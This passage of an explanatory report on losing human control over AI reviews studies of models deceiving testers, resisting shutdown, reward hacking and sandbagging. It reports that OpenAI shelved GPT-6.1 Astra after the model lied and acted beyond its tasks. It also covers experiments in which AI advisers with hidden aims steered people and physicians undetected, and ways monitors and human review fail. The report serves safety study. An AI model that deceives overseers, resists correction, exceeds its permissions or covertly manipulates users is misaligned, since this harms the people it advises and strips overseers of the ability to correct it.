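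An AI system may evade an instruction, a restriction on what it can access, or an attempt to shut it down. It can do so without aiming to gain power. If developers reward it for finishing tasks, it may learn that ignoring an inconvenient rule lets it finish more of them. In the scenarios that worry researchers most, the system has a goal its developers did not intend and resists correction. One reason to expect this resistance, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, is that staying in operation helps a system achieve almost any goal.

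### What researchers have observed

In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to this kind of loss of control. The properties include deceiving people, resisting shutdown, and reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how developers score a system's work. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would apply outside the experiment.

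The review concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. No property received the top rating of "highly plausible".

Deception had the most evidence. Of seven assessments, four gave weak support for it, one gave weak evidence against it, and two were so flawed that the review called them speculative. Both studies of reward hacking found it. In one, models tampered with their own reward in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. Two studies of whether models can copy themselves and keep running without help reached opposite conclusions.

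Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial settings. Researchers often gave a model a goal, told it about a threat to that goal and left it few acceptable ways to respond. In one study of resistance to shutdown, a harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given or playing a role. In another study, deceptive behaviour became much less common when researchers removed explicit information about the threat. None of the 19 studies received the best rating for how well its results would apply elsewhere.

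The review probably made the evidence look stronger than it is, because it favoured influential work, and a study that finds a model deceiving someone attracts more attention than one that finds no deception. On the other hand, the studies covered models available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best ones. Anthropic has since reported that newer models took unauthorised actions in constructed AI lab scenarios and disclosed only some of them. Strong evidence about the most dangerous behaviours may never be available in advance, because a realistic experiment might be too risky to run.

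Stricter raters would have called most of the properties speculative, while more generous ones could have rated deception highly plausible. The studies are good evidence that models can behave this way when researchers set up the right conditions, but they provide little evidence of how often models do so in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

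According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and tried to act beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also reports the cancellation, citing the New York Times.

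A company that gives up a product launch has more at stake than a researcher who publishes a worrying result, so the decision suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously. The decision is weaker evidence about the model, because the reports do not establish how often the model misbehaved, how realistic the tests were, or whether it was pursuing a hidden goal or had learned bad habits in training.

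### Tests in constructed scenarios

In tests like these, researchers put a model in an invented situation where breaking a limit would help it, and record what it does. They can run the same scenario hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, without the model harming anyone.

The main weakness of these tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A model could also look worse than it is if an obviously staged scenario prompts it to act out the expected part. A bad result therefore shows that the behaviour is possible, but a good result is weaker evidence that it won't happen.

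Researchers disagree about how well models recognise tests. Some models have identified them correctly, but they may have seen the published questions during training and remembered them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". This was the only rating that changed direction when the review tried more generous scoring. The best-designed study in the review found that models failed at tasks requiring this ability, but that is less reassuring now that newer models exist.

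More realistic scenarios would make tests harder for models to recognise, though the review cites doubts about whether researchers can keep making them realistic enough. It recommends observing what models do rather than asking them about themselves, because a model's description of itself may just repeat something it learned in training.

### Records of real incidents

Incident records describe what happened when people used a system for real work, so they avoid the problem of artificial settings. The 290 reports of agents mishandling files, for example, came from users.

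People can report only the incidents they notice, so records will contain more clumsy failures than well-hidden ones and would omit any system that concealed its actions successfully. The review warns that people might be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace them to a cause or recover from them. It supports incident reporting but does not consider it sufficient.

Records also rarely show why an incident happened. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood an instruction, copied a bad example or ignored a limit to finish faster. Without knowing how many tasks agents did, nobody can tell from 290 incidents whether they mishandle files once in a thousand tasks or once in a million.

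Past incidents are even less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, point out that no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there is no historical rate to use. There is also no agreed way to break such an event into steps and estimate the probability of each.

### Tracing unsafe actions through a whole system

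Safety engineers in industries such as aviation use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which requires neither a past disaster nor a misbehaving model. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every part works as its designers intended, whereas many older methods start from a broken part and trace its consequences. Barrett and colleagues apply STPA to AI systems and stress that an AI could operate exactly as trained and still contribute to an accident.

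STPA has four steps, which the bank can illustrate:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that sound businesses close for lack of credit. A hazard is that wrong refusals take effect with nobody able to recognise them.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. The software makes a recommendation and the loan officer approves or rejects it, but she hears nothing more about the businesses she refuses.
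3. They look for control actions that would be unsafe, including actions that someone fails to take or takes too late. Here, the officer approves a wrong refusal.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about. She may have lost her skill, or have no time to read the file, or the software may have left out a fact that would have changed her mind.

The fourth step covers both ways of losing control. A deceptive system and a tired reviewer can each lead to the same wrong approval, and the bank needs to prevent both.

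Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents internally. They based the company on public documents and assumed it already had monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what agents could access. One hazard they identified was that safeguards might not match a model's abilities. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule if the company upgraded its model but kept the old safeguards.

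Another method is to look for gaps in how an organisation describes its safety arrangements. In the published documents, Carlucci and colleagues found four responsibilities with nobody named to carry them out, including the authority to pause or restrict an AI system. The documents did name someone who could temporarily expand its use. Companies may have people in these roles without disclosing it, but outsiders cannot check.

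The main weakness of STPA is that it depends on the analysts' judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. An analyst could also easily draw a box marked "human review" without asking whether the human still reads anything. The method doesn't estimate how likely each hazard is, so a company that found 50 would need another way to decide which to fix first. Barrett and colleagues add that their own version does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or systems that modify their own training, which are among the most important cases for active loss of control.

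### How the two routes compare

| | People lose the ability to override | A system acts against its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Skills, fallbacks or institutional room disappear | The system deceives people, resists correction or exceeds its permissions |
| Misaligned goals | Not needed | Central to the worst scenarios, though a learned shortcut can be enough for smaller breaches |
| Speed | Usually months or years | Possibly minutes, or much longer if the system hides what it is doing |
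| Visible signs | Few, because work continues and may improve | Suspicious actions in tests or logs, unless the system conceals them |
| Who could stop it | Employers, professions and regulators | Mainly the developer or the organisation running the system |
| Remedy | Practice, spare staff and protection for people who disagree | Better training of the model, restricted access, monitoring, or not releasing it |

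The difference in goals matters most for the choice of remedy. A system is aligned with its developers if it reliably pursues the objectives they intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* argues that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable. It would, in the sense that it would accept a correction, but somebody would still have to know that a correction was needed. Progress on alignment would therefore help much more with active loss of control than with passive loss of control.

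The remedies for passive loss of control have a similar limit. A bank with skilled, confident loan officers could still lose control of a system that acted faster than they could read or hid files from them. They might notice the consequences sooner, but the bank would also need technical limits on what the system could do.

The two routes also differ in the warning they give. When a model deceives its testers, the developer has a specific event to investigate and a reason to delay the launch. Passive loss of control, however, can look like success. NaviHealth's managers could see that patients' stays matched the forecasts, and a company whose programmers submit more code has little reason to suspect that they understand less of it. As results appear to improve, it becomes harder to justify paying for practice and spare staff.

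Reliance and evasion differ less clearly in speed than in other ways. A hospital could lose its ability to work without AI software over ten years and discover this only on the morning the software fails, while a deceptive AI system might take no harmful action for months.

### Weak reviewers and systems that misbehave

The two routes can also make each other worse. Human review is one defence against a misbehaving system, and people who have stopped checking are less likely to catch one. Carlucci and colleagues include automation bias in code review and declining oversight among the causes of loss of control inside AI companies. They define loss of control as the inability to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition covers both cases where the AI resisted and cases where people stopped checking.

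Suppose an automated monitor catches 90 of every 100 harmful actions and a programmer reviews the other ten. If she catches half, five get through. If she has lost the habit of reading closely and catches only one in 20, nine or ten get through, almost twice as many. The effect could be smaller, because actions the monitor misses may be hard for even a careful programmer to spot. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, people had refused very few of the commands that the automated check missed.

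Losing the ability to work without an AI system causes a different problem. Switching off a misbehaving system is the most basic response, but it only works if the organisation can manage without it. A hospital that suspected its diagnostic software of hiding errors might keep using it because too few doctors could do the work unaided. Its managers would have the evidence and authority to act, but stopping could harm more patients than continuing.

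OpenAI's decision was easier in this respect because GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers yet, so nobody relied on it when it was shelved. If the same behaviour had come to light a year after release, OpenAI would have had to weigh it against the harm of withdrawing a model that other companies had built their work around. Testing before release is valuable partly because people do not yet depend on the model.

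### Advisers with a hidden aim

A misaligned system may not need to break any technical limit if it can persuade people to act for it. An experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 14 September 2026 tested how easily an AI adviser with a hidden aim could change people's preferences. An earlier version of the paper, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes how the experiment worked.

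Researchers randomly assigned 233 participants to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three advisers. Each participant considered three situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had four options, one designed to be best for the person described and three designed to be worse. A worse fitness tracker, for example, might be cheap to buy but need a subscription that eventually exceeded the person's budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the adviser and rated them again.

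All three advisers used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The first had instructions to help the participant without bias. The second had a hidden aim, to promote one of the worse options. Its instructions awarded it 100 points if the participant chose that option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best. The third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three could see the participant's personality profile.

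Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports published results on AI advisers with a hidden aim. These misaligned advisers raised the odds that participants would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times. The share who did so rose by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

An increase in odds is easy to mistake for an equal increase in frequency. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) says that participants chose unfavourable options five to eight times more often. But if the share choosing an unfavourable option rose from 20% to 58%, the odds would be about five and a half times as high, while people would choose it just under three times as often.

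Most participants still considered these advisers helpful.

| Adviser | Called helpful, financial decisions | Called helpful, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 98% | 87% |
| Hidden aim | 87% | 86% |
| Hidden aim and manipulation tactics | 79% | 76% |

For emotional decisions, the adviser with only a hidden aim did almost as well as the neutral one. A company that judged its assistant by user satisfaction could have missed the difference.

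Among people who discussed financial decisions, 13% of those with the second adviser and 29% of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. For emotional decisions, the figures were 8% and 10%. The manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the advisers' influence, so a safeguard that looked only for flattery, false urgency or other familiar tactics could miss much of the problem.

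The participants made hypothetical choices, with no money or friendships at stake. Each of the six combinations of adviser and decision type had only about 39 people, so small differences between groups mean little. The earlier version also reported a gap of about 29 points for emotional decisions, which makes the existence of an effect more certain than its size. The researchers gave the advisers their hidden aim, so the experiment shows what such an adviser could do, not how often one would arise by accident. A company that wanted to sell a worse product could write similar instructions.

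Professional expertise may not protect people much against being steered by an AI. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested 225 physicians on cases from neurocritical care, in which all had expertise. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to guide them towards correct decisions and the other towards harmful ones. Harmful decisions made up 2% of the total under the first set and 49% under the second, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under the second set, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

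These physicians had the formal authority to reject everything the AI suggested. An adversarial system would not have needed to remove that authority, because it could get harmful decisions approved by people who believed they were using their own judgement.

People may defer to an AI even when it has no hidden aims. The agent in the Greenfields trial argued honestly for randomly assigned options, and analysts still followed it 86% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that if experts defer in this way, AI preferences could also determine decisions in AI safety research.

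Limiting what an AI adviser may say can reduce its ability to mislead people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated it more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. But telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief.

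A rule requiring accuracy would be less useful against an adviser that misleads by choosing which true facts to mention. The rule also works only if the model follows it, which is in doubt when a system acts against its limits. A correction does not depend on the model's cooperation, but only someone who knows the advice was wrong can give one.

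## How the ability to override is measured

The simplest measure of human review is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject or change. It misleads because it counts good and bad overrides alike. Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two loan officers each review all 1,000. If each overrides 20, both have an override rate of 2%, even if one officer overrides only wrong recommendations and the other only correct ones.

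| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Officer B | 1 | 19 | 68 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Officer A removes a fifth of the errors, while Officer B increases them by more than a third. Officer B does no better than someone picking 20 files at random, since one recommendation in 20 is wrong. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two officers apart.

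Telling officers A and B apart requires both the share of wrong recommendations each overrides (30% for A and 2% for B) and the share of right ones (0.5% for A and 2% for B). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of people working with AI score both catching errors and leaving correct output alone. The agreement rate has the same weakness as the override rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system will get good results even though they are only complying.

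Researchers can combine the two figures into one, known as d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases wrongly rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Officer A's d′ is about 2.0, and Officer B's is zero, which is what guessing would produce.

Calculating any of this requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and many organisations cannot count their overrides. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), counting overrides requires linking what the AI produced to what a person later did, and working systems often don't record that link.

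When the right answers are known, researchers can sort cases by whether the AI was right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People were much more accurate with the model's answers than without them on the 46 questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it got wrong, where they adopted its answer more than half the time. The comparison with people working alone is essential because questions an AI gets wrong may also be hard for people.

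### Planted errors

In most workplaces nobody knows the right answers in advance, so a tester can plant known errors among already verified cases. This isolates detection, the ability to tell that something is wrong. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used this method, and many airports add images of prohibited items to X-rays of real luggage. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests "mystery shopping" exercises in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

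The main confounder is that planting errors makes them more common. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so a reviewer who finds a planted error every hour may search harder than one who meets a real error twice a year. A test can therefore overstate how well she catches errors in ordinary work. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

The number of test cases limits how precisely the ability to override can be measured. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) calculates the uncertainty for reviewers who catch half of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct cases. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′, a measure of how well a reviewer tells the two apart, is about 0.25. At the same false-alarm rate, the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 31% to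 69%. If each case took 20 minutes, one reviewer would spend 67 hours on a test that could still miss a substantial decline. Pooling results across a team makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show which reviewers have lost the skill.

Planted errors can also help show whether people are deferring to the AI. Gan and Gan use a model based on d′, a measure of how well a person or machine can tell errors from correct output. If the two contribute independent evidence, the square of their combined d′ is the sum of the squares of their individual d′ values. Suppose that, at a 5% false-alarm rate, an officer alone catches 50% of errors and the software alone catches 80%. Together they should catch about 91% at the same false-alarm rate. If they catch only 80%, the officer is adding nothing, perhaps because she accepts whatever the software shows her. But she and the software may instead be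 using the same clues, and the test cannot distinguish this from deference.

Planting errors is risky in a hospital or on a live computer system because testers have to remove them before they take effect. A real malfunction can provide similar evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a US tool that scored calls about possible child neglect or abuse. A technical fault made it display some wrong scores, and call workers were less likely to follow the recommendations in those cases. The workers could see the correct information elsewhere in their records, which probably made the errors easier to resist. The faulty scores were also not assigned at random, so the affected calls may have differed in other ways.

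### Influence and changes of mind

Randomising the AI's recommendation, as the Greenfields trial did with coin flips, isolates the AI's influence. This measures how much the advice swayed people, but not whether they were wrong to be swayed, and it usually doesn't separate the effect of the AI's arguments from the effect of knowing its preference.

Researchers can give decision-makers randomly chosen advice in invented cases, or when the options are equally acceptable. Doing this to a real patient's doctor would be unethical if one option were worse. In real cases, researchers can instead randomise whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation, as in the Wisconsin trial of bail decisions.

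Asking people for a judgement before they see the advice shows who changed their mind and in which direction. Direction matters as much here as it does for overrides. An officer who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the software well, but a simple count of changes would include her along with officers who switch from right to wrong.

The main confounder is that asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's advice can change their final decision. They may defend their first answer, or put little effort into it because they expect the AI to correct it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI's findings from the start with others who first had to record a provisional decision. Those who decided first considered the AI's advice less useful, so recording a decision changed how they judged the advice. Surprisingly, it did not make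 the task longer, which suggests that the method need not slow work down much. To check for the confounder, an organisation could ask for a first judgement in a random sample of cases and compare the final decisions with those in the remaining cases.

### Taking the AI away

Withdrawing the AI tests whether people have kept the skill to work alone, which their results with the AI cannot show. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored by how many of its 64 discs they held at the end. Players with an AI assistant finished with an average of 27, compared with 22 for players without one, but they had no reliable advantage in a later round without it. Among the assisted players, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). Weaker players may have relied on it more, so this does not show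 that doing well with the AI caused players to do worse without it. The assisted players also rated their unaided performance more highly than the other players rated theirs, which is a reason not to use self-ratings to measure skill.

A fall in performance after AI is withdrawn could reflect lower motivation as well as lost skill. Differences in who remains in each group can also affect the results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the paper behind the fractions trial, acknowledges two problems of this kind. More people seem to have dropped out of the group without AI, perhaps leaving the stronger ones. The researchers also excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but participants with AI could have passed that check by submitting its answers. Both problems would make the AI group look worse. Researchers could measure each person's change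 by testing everyone unaided before they get the AI.

In medicine, testing people on simulated cases is safer than withdrawing the AI from real patients, but the cases should resemble the work people would face if the AI failed. If it fails because the work has changed, people will be left with unfamiliar cases.

A test of individual skill does not show whether the whole organisation can work without the system. Suppose a bank receives 300 applications a day and its officers can read 90 without the software. After a five-day outage, 1,050 applicants are waiting, however well the officers judge each file. An exercise in which the whole organisation works without the software would reveal this shortfall. *AI Debris* (2026), which discusses what failed AI systems leave behind, warns that organisations often expect human capability to return once they remove a system, but may lack skilled staff,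 unwritten knowledge and confidence in human decisions.

Gan and Gan give a way to decide how much skill is enough. Suppose people's unaided skill must stay at or above 1 on some scale during an AI outage, they lose 10% of it each month, and new training takes four months to help. To get through those four months, they must start the outage with a skill level of about 1.37 (1 divided by 0.9 three times). They can start lower if doing the work by hand restores their skill, or if qualified help arrives sooner.

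Their simulation also shows why an exercise might produce unexpectedly poor results. An organisation with a very good automated checker catches 99% of errors while the checker works, but its staff have had so little practice that they catch only 22% when it first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker catches 87% while it works and 75% when it first fails. These figures come from a model with chosen values, not from measurements, and the gap mostly closes as staff retrain. The first organisation could catch 51% at the start of the outage if it accepted more false alarms (20% instead of 5%). An exercise should therefore record how many good cases people reject or delay, as well as how many errors they catch.

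Preparation is the main confounder in an exercise. If managers announce the date, bring in their best staff and choose a quiet week, success is weak evidence that the organisation could cope with an outage on a busy Monday. Unannounced exercises are more realistic, but customers may get slower or worse decisions. The ICO's guidance suggests agreeing in advance how long the alternative should replace the AI, which gives the exercise a target.

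### What happens to people who disagree

None of these tests measures institutional room if reviewers know the exercise carries no consequences. A case manager might catch every planted error in a test and still sign a bad recommendation in ordinary work. Researchers therefore need interviews and records to find out who overrode the AI, whether the override stood, how long it took, and what later happened to that person's workload, performance rating and job.

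The ICO's guidance tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it, but such a log misses reviewers who disagreed with the AI and did not override it. In 2019 the regulator also said that reviewers should be confident they will not be penalised for overriding, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). It wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Such monitoring is more sensible than a minimum override rate, which reviewers could meet without assessing the output.

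The main confounder is that people who often disagree with the AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. A reviewer who loses her job after many overrides may also have missed deadlines, as Amber Lynch had at naviHealth. Comparing reviewers with similar accuracy and caseloads would help. Interviews can reach people who disagreed but stayed silent, though those with a grievance may be more willing to talk. In a team of six, a manager could also recognise a critic from a few details, so researchers from outside the organisation should hold the answers.

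### What 1.5 million conversations show

Conversation logs cover far more people than any of these methods. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone, and rated each from none to severe.

| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe cases, share of conversations | Signs that it had happened |
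|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The researchers also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

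Two Claude models processed the conversations, and no human read them. The first model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Small error rates also matter because the behaviour is so rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of reality, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. The figures are more reliable for showing where problems concentrate than for estimating exact rates.

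Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talked about cannot explain all of it. The rise came at around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual. People may have become more willing to disclose personal problems. Or users may have had fewer basic mistakes to complain about as the models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

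Users rated these conversations more positively than average. They gave lower ratings when they had sent a message that the AI drafted and then regretted it.

The study shows potential for harm but not lasting loss, because it looks at each conversation separately. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner may then talk to a friend and decide for herself, or she may follow the advice, regret it and never tell Claude. The logs also contain no test of what she could do without the AI. Sharma and colleagues deliberately measured outcomes rather than capacities, and they do not count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, as when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That loss would still reduce the person's ability to override the GPS when it was wrong.

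### Following one organisation for several years

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names post-deployment research on how people use AI agents and "when and how oversight shifts" as a key priority. It also asks for work on gradual disempowerment and keeping meaningful human control over institutions. But its summary of priorities for loss of control focuses on AI systems: whether they behave differently under test, whether AI supervisors are trustworthy, and how far companies have automated AI research. It does not include measuring whether human supervisors keep their skills.

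A study of one large bank could begin to fill that gap. A bank with 24 lending teams, for example, could introduce its AI software to four randomly chosen teams every four months. Gan and Gan recommend this kind of staggered rollout because the teams still waiting provide a comparison. That comparison would end after 20 months, when the last teams got the software, so the bank should also randomly assign half the teams to work without it one day a fortnight. Researchers could then follow the effect of this regular practice for another three years, including on staff who had never done the job without AI.

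Every six months, the researchers would measure officers' expertise by having them judge new files containing planted errors, with and without the software. These tests also give officers practice, which could preserve the skill being measured, so the researchers should leave some officers untested until the end. To measure the fallback, the researchers would have selected teams handle simulated applications without the software for a week each year, at normal volume and on dates the teams did not know in advance.

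An officer's institutional room to override the software has to be measured during real work. In a random sample of files, she would record her view before seeing the recommendation, record it again after seeing it, where her managers could not see her answer, and then sign the official decision. A change between the first two answers shows the software's influence. If she privately rejects a recommendation but signs it, something other than her judgement decided the matter. Interviews and personnel records would help establish whether the cause was fear, workload or a reasonable bank policy. The bank would have to agree not to use the private answers or test results to discipline anyone, or officers would start giving the answers they thought their managers wanted.

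Some results would count clearly against the concern. Teams that had used the software for years might catch as many planted errors unaided as they did before they adopted it, in tests with enough cases to rule out all but a small decline. They might also finish the exercises on time, sign what they privately believed, and suffer no penalty for disagreeing. Gan and Gan write that relying on an automated checker need not weaken the fallback if training maintains people's ability at modest cost. A loss of ability would also be much less worrying if a week of practice reversed it than if recovery took a year, provided the bank could manage for that week.

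If skill fell just as much in teams still waiting for the software, the cause would probably be something else, such as staff turnover or a change in the kinds of business applying. Good results at one bank would show that years of reliance need not remove the ability to override, though the same might not be true in hospitals or courts. A fall in the bank's override rate would not show that officers had lost this ability, because it could mean that they had stopped checking or that the software had improved.

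## Rules and training meant to keep override possible

A bank can test whether its loan officers can still override its software, but testing alone does not preserve that ability. European lawmakers have tried to preserve it by placing duties on the companies that make and use AI. Airlines and their regulators have faced a similar problem for decades and rely more on practice.

### What the EU AI Act requires

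The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The credit category covers lending to individuals, so the loan officer's business loans would mostly fall outside it, but software her bank used for personal loans would count.

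Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable those people to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
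- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

The deployer, such as a bank that uses the software, has separate duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

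On paper, these rules cover much of the expertise and institutional freedom that reviewers need to override an AI. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and neither article sets a minimum time per case, requires practice without the AI, or protects a reviewer who often disagrees with it. Deployers have a duty to suspend a dangerous system, but neither article requires them to have a fallback for working without it. A hospital with too few doctors able to work unaided might have to choose between breaking the law and turning patients away.

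The provision on automation bias is probably the weakest, because people can know about the bias and still show it. In the trial that Sánchez describes, wrong advice misled physicians even after they had training in AI literacy.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers would each accept 30% of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 9%, but the figure could stay near 30% if the same lookalikes fool them both. EU or national law can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where someone can lose their freedom because of a wrong match.

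### What applies in December 2026

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data protection law on automated decisions | Applies |
| AI literacy (Article 4 of the AI Act) | Applies, in a weaker form since July |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as hiring and personal credit | Start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
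| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in products such as medical devices | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start | Apply only after a significant design change, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The literacy duty used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Even the stronger version covered only understanding of AI, so a loan officer could know enough about AI to satisfy it and still be unable to read a set of accounts.

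The exemption for older systems could last a long time. A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules start can keep selling the same type and model unchanged. A bank could therefore buy lending software in 2029 that neither article covers. Frequent updates may limit this, but providers and regulators could easily disagree about whether retraining a model is a significant change to its design.

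Lawmakers said they delayed the rule because technical standards were late, many national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date risked significantly raising companies' costs. Those are fair reasons, but the delay also gives organisations more than a year to reorganise around AI, and let skilled staff go, before anyone can require them to assign competent overseers.

### When a score is already the decision

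An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already limits automated decisions. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision.

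SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

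The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

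As a result, a company may produce such a score only if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person must also be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

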